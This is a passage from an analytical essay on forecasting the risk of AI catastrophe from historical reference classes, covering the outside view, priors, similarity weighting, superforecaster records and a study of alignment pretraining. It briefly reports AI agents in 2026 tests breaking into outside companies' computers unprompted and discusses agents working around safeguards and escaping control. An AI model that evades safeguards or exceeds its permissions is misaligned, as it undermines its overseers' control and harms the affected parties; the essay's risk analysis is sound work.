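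Unlike electricity, an AI agent plans its own steps, so it may find ways around a safeguard that the safeguard's designers never considered. This also weakens the argument about smaller jobs. An over-literal system would fail them, but a system that understood what its testers wanted could pass even if it had other aims. Nobody instructed the agents that broke into outside companies' computers during tests in 2026 to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people discovered the break-ins and could then tighten the controls, which is how other technologies became safer.

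Each class is useful for some questions. Past technologies are probably the best guide to how quickly hospitals will adopt AI, because that depends on the hospitals. They are a worse guide to whether a restriction will hold against something that benefits from getting around it. A better class for that question might be defences against clever opponents, such as banks' defences against fraud or prisons' defences against escape. These defences fail regularly but seldom completely. The people running them have centuries of experience, nearly all of it against opponents about as intelligent as themselves.

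Calling AI an agent does not make disaster likely by itself, since most made agents never turn on their makers.

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political theorists at Georgetown University, think that such disputes have less to do with computer science than they appear to. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they leave aside whether AI will be good or bad and ask why people disagree about whether it will transform society at all. They find that the two camps differ on three questions that knowing how a neural network works does not settle: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run.

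People who expect AI to change everything also appeal to history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees AI as the next step in an acceleration he traces back to the Big Bang. More than a century ago, the historian Henry Adams similarly extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Both sides use a reference class, but this side looks at how quickly inventions followed one another, while the other looks at what individual inventions did.

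Fisher and Severini conclude that policymakers should listen to a wider range of experts. That is sensible for questions about how societies absorb inventions, which a historian may understand better than an engineer. But a historian has no special knowledge of whether a particular AI system would evade its supervisors.

### Lessons from nuclear weapons

Some people who accept that AI is a technology think it should be compared with nuclear weapons rather than electricity, because both could kill vast numbers of people and rival governments have raced to build both. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI.

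Nuclear weapons and AI differ in ways that matter for policy. The weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than a uranium plant, and private companies do much of the AI research. People agree about what a nuclear bomb does, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how fast it will develop. Critics often conclude that the analogy is useless.

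Hatz disagrees, because she finds that many authors use the nuclear comparison in ways that don't require the two cases to be alike. Some borrow a concept from it. In the Cold War, each superpower held back partly because it expected that launching a nuclear attack would lead to its own destruction. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea to AI, proposing that countries could deter one another from racing towards superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The nuclear case suggested the idea, but whether the threat would work depends on facts about data centres and spies.

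Other authors look for warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and noted that Soviet spies penetrated it despite its security. He concluded that a leading AI developer should not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work just before it builds a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind.

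The most discussed warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. The works that Hatz reviews contain several explanations: the Cold War, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics, and Soviet suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. If Soviet suspicion was the cause, that would suggest offering rivals a fairer deal on AI, but if the Cold War was the cause, perhaps no deal could have succeeded.

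We can't tell from a single case which explanation is right. There has been only one first atomic bomb and one Cold War, so nobody can compare the Baruch Plan with similar proposals made under different conditions. Hatz is right that the plan can widen people's sense of what is politically possible, because great powers did seriously discuss giving up their most powerful weapon to an international body. But we can't estimate from one case how often such talks succeed.

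She also points out that differences between the cases can be informative. If inspectors could verify a nuclear treaty by tracking uranium, and AI has no equivalent, that is a reason to look for something else to track, such as advanced chips.

All these lessons are about people. Nuclear history can help predict what governments will do when they want to get a dangerous technology before their rivals do. But because a bomb has no disposition, that history provides no evidence about what an AI would try to do.

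### Claims that AI is unlike anything before

Someone who dislikes every available reference class can say that advanced AI belongs to none of them. In 2026 a critic of arguments about AI risk objected that this reply makes those arguments impossible to refute. Believers can answer comparisons with past technologies by saying that superintelligence is different, and they can answer obstacles, such as the time it takes to build factories, by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around them. Because nobody has described the future system in detail, believers can claim that it differs from any precedent in whatever respect their argument requires. Good behaviour by present systems doesn't count against the theory either, since the theory is about later ones. The critic thinks this is why people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1% or 50%.

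The critic adds that predicting an unprecedented system from first principles should be even harder than explaining well-documented past events, which is already hard. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet contributed to growth.

This second argument undermines precedents as well. If we don't know why slavery ended, we can't say whether the same cause would restrain an AI. The argument gives everyone good reason to be less confident, but not to prefer the record of past technologies.

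One reader accepted that history is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but not to whether AI could eventually do all intellectual work. The reader argued that electricity and television never did that, but nobody could describe how they might have. The mechanism is much clearer with AI, since developers are training systems on that work.

A known mechanism can justify leaving a reference class. A forecaster in 1938 could have studied every bomb ever built and wrongly concluded that no future bomb would be thousands of times more powerful. The heaviest conventional bomb dropped in the Second World War weighed about 10 tonnes, while the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. By 1942 physicists had good grounds for expecting such a bomb. They had measured the energy released by a splitting uranium atom, which is millions of times that released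 by a molecule of TNT, and had shown in a Chicago laboratory that one splitting atom could set off others. The earlier bombs all used chemical explosives, and the physicists could explain why the limits of those explosives would not apply.

Most people who think their case is unique have no such explanation. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met their targets for both cost and time. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues also found that managers who considered their project unique tended to get worse results. He plausibly suggests that managers who think nobody has done anything similar don't try to learn from others' experience. Often a project is new only to the people doing it, as California's high-speed railway was new to the United States but not to Japan or France. Believing a project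 is unique need not cause the worse results, though, because difficult projects may both feel unusual and go badly.

Flyvbjerg also shows what to do when a project has few precedents. A Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of closing down nuclear power stations and storing their waste, which hardly anyone had finished doing. Flyvbjerg suggested using the overruns on roads, bridges and railways as a minimum for the nuclear overrun, because the nuclear work was unlikely to be less risky. A reference class that doesn't quite fit can still give a bound if we have reason to expect the new case to fall on one side of it.

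His projects are only a partial guide to AI. Tens of thousands of railways, dams and computer systems have been finished or abandoned, so a builder who claims that a new one is unique is probably wrong. An AI more capable than people at most intellectual work would be new, because no one has yet created such a being. The question is whether that difference matters for the forecast.

The example of the physicists in 1942 suggests what a fair claim of novelty requires. They identified what was new, explained how it would change the outcome, and had evidence for it that did not come from imagining the bomb. The Chicago experiment could also have failed, which would have shown others that they were wrong.

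The claim that AI agents plan their own steps comes fairly close to this standard. Electricity doesn't plan, and an agent that does could find a way around a safeguard. Researchers can test the claim by watching whether agents work around restrictions more often as they become more capable. If agents instead became steadily more obedient, people who rely on this difference should worry less. The claim that a superintelligence would find a way is much worse by this standard, because the way is unspecified and no evidence could count against the claim before a superintelligence exists.

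A claim about how unusual AI is also has to apply to precedents on both sides. Someone who dismisses the record of electricity because AI is too strange can't then rely on the extinction of the moa, since AI is at least as unlike the Polynesian settlers who hunted it. Optimists who call AI an ordinary tool must be equally consistent when they predict that it will cure diseases no tool has cured.

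Finally, rejecting a reference class does not by itself justify a new estimate. A good reason to set aside the record of past technologies removes some of the support for thinking the risk from AI is low, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 90%.

### Reference class tennis

Critics use the term "reference class tennis" for an argument in which two people keep answering each other's reference class with a different one. For example, one says that technologies have never wiped out humanity, the other says that dominant species often wipe out weaker ones, and each insists that AI belongs in the class they chose. The argument can go on indefinitely because neither person is wrong about the data.

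Freitas-Groff thinks this objection to reference classes is informative but not fatal. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of rates suggests a reasonable range. It also helps to know which classes someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. These points are right, but his own range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which is wide enough for people to keep disagreeing about which class to use.

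*The Outside View isn't magic*, an essay from 2017, suggests that people can stop arguing about reference classes once they understand the causes well enough. Its example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For instance, schools that the government rewards for test results find ways to raise the results without teaching children more. Someone who knew only the slogan might argue about whether a new policy belongs in the same class as school tests. Understanding how the law works lets them check instead whether anyone both gains from a better score and has the power to distort it. A central bank can aim at national output without much trouble because each shoe factory's sales are far too small a part of the figure for the owner to gain by faking them.

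Knowing when training produces a system that has the goal of escaping control would settle much of the argument about AI. Researchers don't know this yet, so people still disagree about which reference class to use.

### The quarrel over the outside view

The case for using reference classes comes mainly from psychology. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman was working with a group on a school textbook in Israel, and the members estimated that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar groups had taken. The expert realised that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, though he hadn't thought of those groups when he gave his own optimistic estimate. The group took eight more years. In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote that the outside view, which bases an estimate on similar cases, is much more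 likely to be realistic than the inside view, which bases it on the details of the case at hand, provided that people apply both methods equally well.

Hanson brought this advice into the debate about AI. In 2008 he warned that people who know the details of a case nearly always find reasons why the usual rates don't apply to it, as investors did before the dot-com crash. He expected to hear such reasons about AI and recommended treating them with some suspicion.

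His own forecast shows that the outside view need not be conservative. He compared machine minds with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and estimated that farming and industry each made economic growth many times faster. If machine minds sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double in weeks or months instead of a decade or two.

*The Outside View isn't magic* objects that Hanson's trend has very few points, which he may have selected because they fitted, and that each of these changes has its own local explanation, so a single law is unlikely to connect them. A reader replied that the changes might share a cause, since each may have affected how quickly new ideas spread. The printing press, for example, could have done for industry what better social learning did for early humans. If so, the changes form a much better reference class than they appear to, but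 three events are too few to test this.

Yudkowsky complained in 2010 that people were using the phrase "outside view" to stop conversations. The method's main appeal is that it works even when it feels wrong, so a person who uses it can dismiss any specific argument about AI as a misleading detail, and can treat a more convincing argument as more suspicious. Freitas-Groff agrees that this is a misuse, and says that a reference class should start a conversation instead of ending it. Hanson is also right to warn that people invent excuses for ignoring base rates, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint.

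Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, he wrote, but he had heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea was too weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class. Psychologists' experiments support forecasting from a reference class, but the other methods benefit from its good reputation. He wanted speakers to name their method, so that listeners could ask which class they had chosen and why.

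Some readers thought this went too far. One had rarely been confused by the term "outside view", and suspected that most intellectuals still pay too little attention to base rates. That reader preferred "an outside view" to "the outside view", as a reminder that there are several. This small change would make it harder to present the technology record as the only reasonable reference class.

Yudkowsky had the opposite worry, that people would keep reasoning as before and call it reference class forecasting. He suggested that if the new case differs from the examples in a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is only making an analogy. He said the experiments that support the outside view involve cases like predicting how late someone will finish their Christmas shopping from how late they finished in previous years. Another reader replied that even this requires judging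 whether this year is like the others, so forecasting and analogy differ in degree.

The test is still useful, though its result depends on which differences matter. Cars, electricity and the internet have little in common, and in many respects AI is no further from them than they are from each other. But an AI agent chooses what to do next, which none of them does, and that is the important difference for whether AI will stay under control. Humans, apes and invasive rats all evolved to compete for food and territory, and AI did not. For predicting how advanced AI would behave, then, the two most commonly used classes are closer to analogies than to reference classes, and the percentages drawn from them deserve no more confidence than an analogy would.

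## Forecasting from several imperfect reference classes

Someone deciding how to regulate advanced AI needs an estimate of the risk, even if every available reference class fits AI badly. They could use the rate from the least bad class, or they could use several classes and treat the disagreement between them as a sign of how uncertain the estimate is. Statisticians have good methods for the second approach, but each one requires a judgement that can't be made from the data alone.

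### An outcome that has never happened

No invention has wiped out humanity, but an observed rate of zero doesn't make extinction impossible. Forecasters therefore usually start with a prior, their belief about the rate before looking at the record.

One convenient family of priors, the Beta distributions, works like an imaginary record added to the real one. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior adds *a* catastrophes and *b* harmless cases. After *n* real cases without a catastrophe, the estimated chance of one in the next case is

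*a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*)

For past technologies, Freitas-Groff used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which adds half a catastrophe and half a harmless case to the record. After *n* harmless inventions and no catastrophes, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1), or 0.61% for 81 inventions. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every possible rate as equally likely at the start, gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or 1.2% for the same inventions. Statisticians use both priors to represent ignorance, but the second estimate is about twice the first.

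Others would say they aren't ignorant, because killing everyone is hard and few inventions could do it. They might choose Beta(0.01, 0.99), which also adds only one imaginary case but counts it as 99% harmless. The table compares the three priors. Its last column is for a hypothetical record in which eight of the 81 inventions had been catastrophic and someone had survived to count them.

| Prior | 9 cases, no catastrophes | 81 cases, no catastrophes | 81 cases, 8 catastrophes |
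|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 9.1% | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 5.0% | 0.61% | 10.4% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.10% | 0.012% | 9.8% |

The three forecasters would nearly agree if there were eight catastrophes on record, but with none, their estimates differ by a factor of up to a hundred. More harmless inventions would lower all three estimates without shrinking the ratios between them. The estimates therefore depend mostly on the prior. If someone reports 0.61% as the extinction risk implied by history, that figure comes mostly from the half a catastrophe they assumed in their prior.

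History limits how high the rate could be. Freitas-Groff calculated the rate at which a record with no extinctions would have had only a 1% chance of occurring. For 81 inventions it is 5.5%, so a much higher rate would be hard to believe. For nine broad categories of invention it is 40%, which rules out little. This limit doesn't require a prior, but it depends on how finely one divides the history of technology.

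Another way to estimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster is to extrapolate from smaller ones. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay by an AI researcher, counts eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Events that killed at least 10% happened about a tenth as often. If the same pattern continued to human extinction, the risk would be 0.02% a year, or about 1% over fifty years.

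We have little reason to trust the pattern that far. It already fails at the other end of the scale, where events that killed 0.1% of people were less than half as common as it predicts. Also, all eleven events were epidemics, wars or famines, which tend to subside before killing everyone.

The essay uses its data better when it looks for causes. None of the eleven was caused by a technology alone, so calling AI a technology doesn't justify an estimate far above the usual rate. But the things that did kill people on this scale, or drove other species extinct, often copied themselves, as germs do, or acted together, as armies do, and AI systems can do both.

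A list of dangerous properties taken only from disasters would also select on the outcome, since most germs and most organised groups never cause a catastrophe. The essay partly avoids this by asking why most predators don't exterminate their prey. A predator that eats nearly all its prey usually starves, and the prey recover. The predators that did exterminate their prey were mostly newcomers that had other food, and the prey had not adapted to them. This suggests asking whether AI would depend on people, which is more useful than asking whether it is a technology.

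### Weighting cases by similarity

A forecaster can treat a past case as partly belonging to a reference class. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) gives the example of Mary, a patient who wants to know whether an operation will succeed. Her doctor has records of other patients, but they differ from her in age, weight and blood pressure. He may have no records of patients exactly like Mary, but if he counts all patients equally, he ignores differences that matter.

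Their solution is to count every patient but give more weight to those who resemble Mary:

probability of success = total similarity of the successful cases ÷ total similarity of all cases

If all cases are equally similar to the one being forecast, the formula gives the ordinary base rate. If only exact matches count, it gives the rate in the narrowest class, which is what Reichenbach recommended.

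The formula also has a mathematical justification. In *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) proved that forecasts meeting a few conditions must be weighted averages of this general kind. The main condition is that combining two sets of records should produce a forecast somewhere between the forecasts from each set alone. For example, if one hospital's records suggest a 60% chance of success and another's suggest 70%, the combined records should suggest a chance between 60% and 70%.

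The table applies the formula to four made agents. Two imaginary judges, Ana and Ben, score how similar each one is to advanced AI.

| Case | Turned on its maker? | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mamluks | Yes | 6 | 1 |
| India's army | No | 4 | 3 |
| The East India Company | No | 4 | 6 |
| Sheepdogs | No | 1 | 10 |
| Resulting probability | | 6 ÷ 15 = 40% | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% |

Ana thinks the important thing about AI is that it can plan and cooperate with others like it. Ben thinks the important thing is that its makers select its behaviour over and over again, as dog breeders do. Neither has made an arithmetical mistake or misremembered any history. (Neither percentage means anything as a forecast, because these are four well-known cases and not a sample.)

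Choosing the similarity scores takes judgement, and Billot and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't help with it. Gilboa and colleagues propose learning the scores from the data instead. The doctor would start by guessing how much weight to give each feature, then use those weights to predict the result of each past operation from all the others. He would adjust the weights until the predictions were as accurate as possible. If patients with similar blood pressure tended to have similar results, blood pressure would end up with a large weight.

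This plan is sensible for a hospital with thousands of records, but it would not settle the disagreement between Ana and Ben, even if a historian assembled a large and fair sample of made agents. People who argue about AI care a great deal about its ability to copy itself exactly and its developers' ability to adjust its weights. No army or company has had either feature, and nobody can learn how much a feature matters from cases that all lack it.

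Gilboa and colleagues describe two other limits that matter for AI. One is that the formula cannot follow a trend. Suppose an outcome occurred in 10% of cases at the first level of some feature, 20% at the second, 30% at the third and 40% at the fourth. Most people would guess 50% for the fifth level, but a weighted average of past cases can't go above 40%. If more capable agents have been steadily more dangerous, or steadily safer, the formula won't extend that trend to an agent more capable than all of them.

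Forecasting from a reference class also assumes that past cases don't affect later ones. One patient's operation seldom changes another's chances, but each war in the Middle East changes the chance of the next, because governments learn from it and acquire new grievances. Gilboa and colleagues know of no intuitive way to assign an objective probability to such a war. AI is more like these wars than like operations, since developers change their methods after a failure and AI systems can learn from published accounts of it.

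Billot and colleagues note that their formula gives a probability of zero to anything that has never happened. Someone using it to estimate the risk of human extinction would still need a prior.

### Averaging the estimates

*Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 essay by an experienced forecaster, explains why anyone would consult several reference classes. To estimate how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live, you could look at North Korean men, at his father and grandfather, or at dictators of small countries. Each class reflects a different idea of what is likely to kill him, so a forecaster who isn't sure which idea is right has a reason to use more than one.

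The forecaster then has to combine the results from the different classes, and the choice of average can affect the forecast more than the historical record does. Using the same set of classes, Freitas-Groff got a 3.75% chance of human extinction within fifty years with the arithmetic mean and 0.032% with the geometric mean of the odds.

Two of his classes show why. He got an average of 6.7% from newly dominant species and 0.0054% from known extinction threats, such as asteroids. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is about 3.3%. To get the geometric mean, we convert both to odds, multiply them and take the square root, which comes to about 0.2%.

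If the estimate for known threats had been ten times lower, the arithmetic mean would still be about 3.3%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.06%. Nobody knows enough about AI to tell a risk of 0.005% from one of 0.0005%, so it is odd for the answer to depend on the difference. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff replaced his zeros with the next-lowest figure to prevent this.

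The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. A class with a rate of 60% and a weight of one-tenth adds six percentage points to the estimate, however low the other rates are. An advocate could raise the estimate by adding one class with a high rate.

Whether to use the geometric or the arithmetic mean depends on why the estimates differ. The geometric mean is reasonable when several people have measured the same thing and each is off by some factor. The arithmetic mean is right when one of the classes is the correct guide but we don't know which. If there is a 50% chance that AI resembles a new dominant species and a 50% chance that it resembles the known threats, the rules of probability give 0.5 × 6.7% + 0.5 × 0.0054%, which is the arithmetic mean.

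Most arguments about AI are of this second kind, because people disagree about what AI is like. The arithmetic mean is therefore usually the better default, provided that the weights are probabilities the forecaster actually believes. Giving six classes one-sixth each just because there are six is no more neutral than any other choice. As a reader of *Multitudinous outside views* pointed out, some classes apply less well than others, and some overlap so much that they should hardly count as two. Cars, lorries and buses, for example, shouldn't be weighted as three separate classes.

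Another reader offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem of choosing and weighting reference classes. The essay's author replied that weights are better than nothing but that understanding the process helps more. The author had forecast share prices using option prices, which already reflect what traders expect, and reports beating other skilled forecasters who had built their own models from past prices. No similar prices exist for human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

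### Why more cases may not help

Some forecasters hope to make up for imperfect reference classes by collecting many cases. A statistical formula shows why this has limited value. Suppose we have *k* classes with *n* cases in each. The standard deviation of the underlying rates across classes is τ (tau). Cases within a class also differ, since some armies revolt and others don't, and their standard deviation is σ (sigma).

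Advanced AI would be a new class with its own rate. If we use the average of the *k* known classes as our forecast of that rate, the variance of our error is

τ²(1 + 1/*k*) + σ²/(*nk*)

The formula adds up three sources of error:

- The new class will differ from the average of all such classes, just as the known ones do. This contributes τ².
- We don't know that average and have to estimate it from only *k* classes. This contributes τ²/*k*.
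- We know each class's rate only roughly, because we have only *n* cases from it. This contributes σ²/(*nk*).

Adding cases to each class shrinks only the last of these. Adding more classes shrinks the second and third, but counting doesn't remove the first.

Suppose a historian studies 100 cases from each of four reference classes and records how often the makers permanently lost control. The rates in this example are invented.

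| Class (invented figures) | Cases | Makers lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Slave armies | 100 | 20% |
| Companies | 100 | 5% |
| Domestic animals | 100 | 2% |
| Software | 100 | 1% |

The makers lost control in 28 of the 400 cases, or 7%, with a textbook 95% interval of 4.5% to 9.5%. These figures estimate the chance for another case drawn from the same mixture of armies, companies, animals and programs. AI is not drawn from that mixture, so the narrow interval doesn't make the pooled rate a reliable forecast for it.

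The four rates have a variance of 78 squared percentage points, so τ is about 8.8 points. A little of that spread would be chance, but this makes little difference here. The average σ² within the classes is about 593. The variance of the forecast error is therefore 78 × 1.25 + 593 ÷ 400, or about 99, which gives a standard deviation of 9.95 points. If the historian spent years expanding each class from 100 cases to 10,000, the standard deviation would fall to 9.87 points.

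Spreading the original 400 cases over sixteen classes would help more. If those classes varied as much as the first four, the typical error would fall to about 9.2 points. Spreading the cases over even more classes could not bring it below 8.8.

A rate can't be negative, so statisticians often calculate the interval using the logarithm of the odds. They also widen it when they have only a few classes, such as the four here, because so few rates give only a rough idea of how much classes vary. This method gives a central estimate of about 4% for the new class, with an 80% interval from 0.3% to 34% and a 95% interval from 0.03% to 85%.

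That upper limit is reasonable even though none of the four rates exceeds 20%. The highest rate is twenty times the lowest, and when classes vary that much, a fifth could easily fall well outside the range of the first four. The interval would be wide even if the historian had made no mistakes.

The forecast range may still be too narrow, because the calculation treats AI and the other four classes as random draws from the same population. But slave armies are on the list because some of them famously revolted, and AI may differ from all four classes in a way that matters more than any of the differences among them.

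We can narrow the forecast by explaining why the classes differ. Suppose slave armies revolted more often than sheepdogs mainly because soldiers can plan together and have weapons. We could then ask how far AI shares those features, and τ² would include only the variation between classes that they don't explain. If they explained three-quarters of that variance, τ would fall by half.

But four rates can't establish such an explanation. Unlike sheepdogs, slave soldiers also speak a language, use money and resent their condition, and any of these differences would fit the rates equally well. Evidence for a cause has to come from elsewhere, such as comparisons within a class or experiments on AI systems.

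### Tests of the methods

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people forecast better when they use past cases. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They base their forecasts on plans and scenarios instead, which makes the forecasts too optimistic, as happened with Kahneman's textbook.

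Flyvbjerg has the most data. In 2002 he and his colleagues reported on 258 transport projects. Railways had cost on average about 45% more than their planners forecast, and roads about 20% more. Soon afterwards, the British government began telling transport planners to add a percentage to their budgets based on past overruns. A planner who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget on a railway had to add 57%.

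These corrections work because the errors mostly go in one direction and we can measure them on many finished railways. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe may also be biased, but we don't know which way. A developer may be too optimistic about its own product, while someone who has spent years studying disasters may find them too easy to imagine. So we can't use Flyvbjerg's percentages to decide whether to raise or lower an estimate of the danger.

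*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) is a closer test of historical analogies. Green and Armstrong suspected that people who use analogies informally stop at the first one that supports what they already think. Their example is US officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine after looking at only one comparable port, Milford Haven in Wales. A supertanker later ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

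Green and Armstrong devised a more disciplined procedure. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many analogies as they can, notes the similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. The administrator then forecasts with a fixed rule, which in this study was to take the outcome of the analogy with the highest score.

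They tried the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised most of the conflicts so that the experts wouldn't recognise them, and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 28% |
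| Experts using unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 97 | 46% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy rose most in the quarrel over the dam, from 50% to 92%, but fell from 73% to 57% in the nurses' dispute. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Discussing the problem with others didn't help.

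Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The experts who could think of an analogy may have known more about the subject, although those who tried and failed to think of one did slightly better than those who were never asked to try. The study also covered only eight conflicts, and the overall difference was only just large enough to pass a standard statistical test.

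Even so, experts using their unaided judgement again did little better than chance in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), which compares 106 expert forecasts of the same eight conflicts with 169 by novices. An expert on AI or history who simply states what a precedent implies is probably using the weakest of these methods.

The results are only mildly encouraging for forecasting by analogy. The structured forecasts were wrong more often than right, even though the conflicts were familiar kinds of human dispute with a short list of possible outcomes. In related experiments on these conflicts, students who acted out the roles of the people involved made the most accurate forecasts, outperforming forecasters who looked for similar conflicts.

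In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) compared forecasts based on a few analogies with forecasts based on many. In a study of private-equity investments, forecasts from a reference class did better than forecasts from a few cases the decision maker already knew. In a study of film revenues, weighting the cases in a reference class by similarity produced better forecasts than regression.

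All these studies support using more cases and choosing them more systematically. But they looked at decisions of a kind that investors, film studios and employers had faced many times, and the researchers could check the answers. Nobody has tested whether the methods work for a new kind of agent, so assuming that they do would be a further extrapolation.

### How forecasters have done on AI

Freitas-Groff cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. Tetlock calls the people with the best records in his tournaments "superforecasters". Their AI forecasts are therefore some evidence of how well this method works for AI.

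In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams for months, and then revised them. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The arguments did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

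When the institute later checked the forecasts whose dates had passed, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups had predicted when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030, but an AI reached that standard in July 2025.

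The experts were closer, but they too had expected slower progress, so reliance on base rates may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it. A reader of *Multitudinous outside views* observed that forecasting from a base rate means assuming the future will be like the average of the past, while extending a trend line means assuming change will continue. AI's test scores were rising quickly, so an average of past years was bound to be too low. Gilboa and colleagues found the same weakness in similarity weighting.

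The forecasters' errors were about capability. They don't show that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction, because nobody has been able to test that forecast. If the risk in each group's forecast were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters would have expected about a 0.02% chance of human extinction by 2026, and the experts about 0.15%. Our survival to 2026 therefore favours the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 1.001, which is almost no evidence.

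The two kinds of forecast are connected, though. Suppose someone in 2022 had put the chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2100 at 40%, and the chance of extinction if it did at 1%. Their overall estimate would have been 0.4%. If they now became certain that it would arrive by then, their estimate would rise to 1%, so underestimating progress could have lowered it by at most 0.6 percentage points.

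The rest depends on the 1% figure, which is about how AI would behave and whether people could control it. Faster progress might raise that figure too, by leaving less time to prepare. But forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on mathematics tests haven't necessarily underestimated the risk of extinction, and predicting that progress correctly doesn't make someone much more credible about extinction. In the institute's results, people who did better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about the long-term risk.

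### A procedure

The following steps use the methods where they help and expose the judgements that they can't replace.

1. Describe the outcome and the period precisely enough that two people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened. "AI goes badly" is too vague. "An AI system keeps running for a month after its developer tries to shut it down" is better.
2. Break the forecast into parts, such as whether advanced AI arrives, whether it is misaligned, whether it could overcome people's attempts to control it, and how much harm would follow. Different classes may be useful for different parts.
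3. Choose several reference classes for each part before looking at their rates. Include at least one that an opponent would choose, and treat classes that overlap heavily as one.
4. Count the uneventful cases in each class as well as the striking ones. If the outcome has never occurred, calculate the rate under at least two priors and report both.
5. Ask what caused the outcome in each class, whether AI shares that cause, and what might block it. Use the answers to set the weights, and write down the reasons so that other people can try their own.
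6. Take the arithmetic mean if the main doubt is which class is the right guide. Calculate the geometric mean too. If it is very different, say so, because the average is then doing much of the work.
7. Base the width of the interval on how much the classes differ from one another, and not on the total number of cases.
8. Update the result with evidence about AI itself. If the classes suggest a 4% risk and a new finding is three times as likely in a world where AI is dangerous as in one where it is safe, the risk rises to about 11%.
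9. Use the same reasoning to predict something that will happen within a year or two, such as how often AI agents break a rule during tests. Check the prediction when the time comes, and change the weights if it was wrong.

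## What AI systems themselves have shown

Using most precedents to predict AI behavior requires an argument that whatever caused the past outcome would also be present in AI. Part of that argument is easy to make for language models, because they learn by predicting human writing. To predict what a frightened courtier will say next, a model has to capture something of how frightened people behave. The human record is therefore one cause of these systems' behavior, as well as a point of comparison.

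Humanity's past influences AI systems through the text they are trained on, which is a distorted record of behaviour. Chroniclers wrote more about coups than about quiet reigns, and novelists invented robots that kill people. An AI system trained on such a novel might imitate it, even though the novel is no evidence of how often created agents rebel.

### Changing the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI affects how AI behaves. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights (small by current standards), and changed only the text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most documents about AI, along with hostile portrayals of other nonhuman intelligent beings. The other two got the ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1% of the total,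 in which an AI faced a tempting choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

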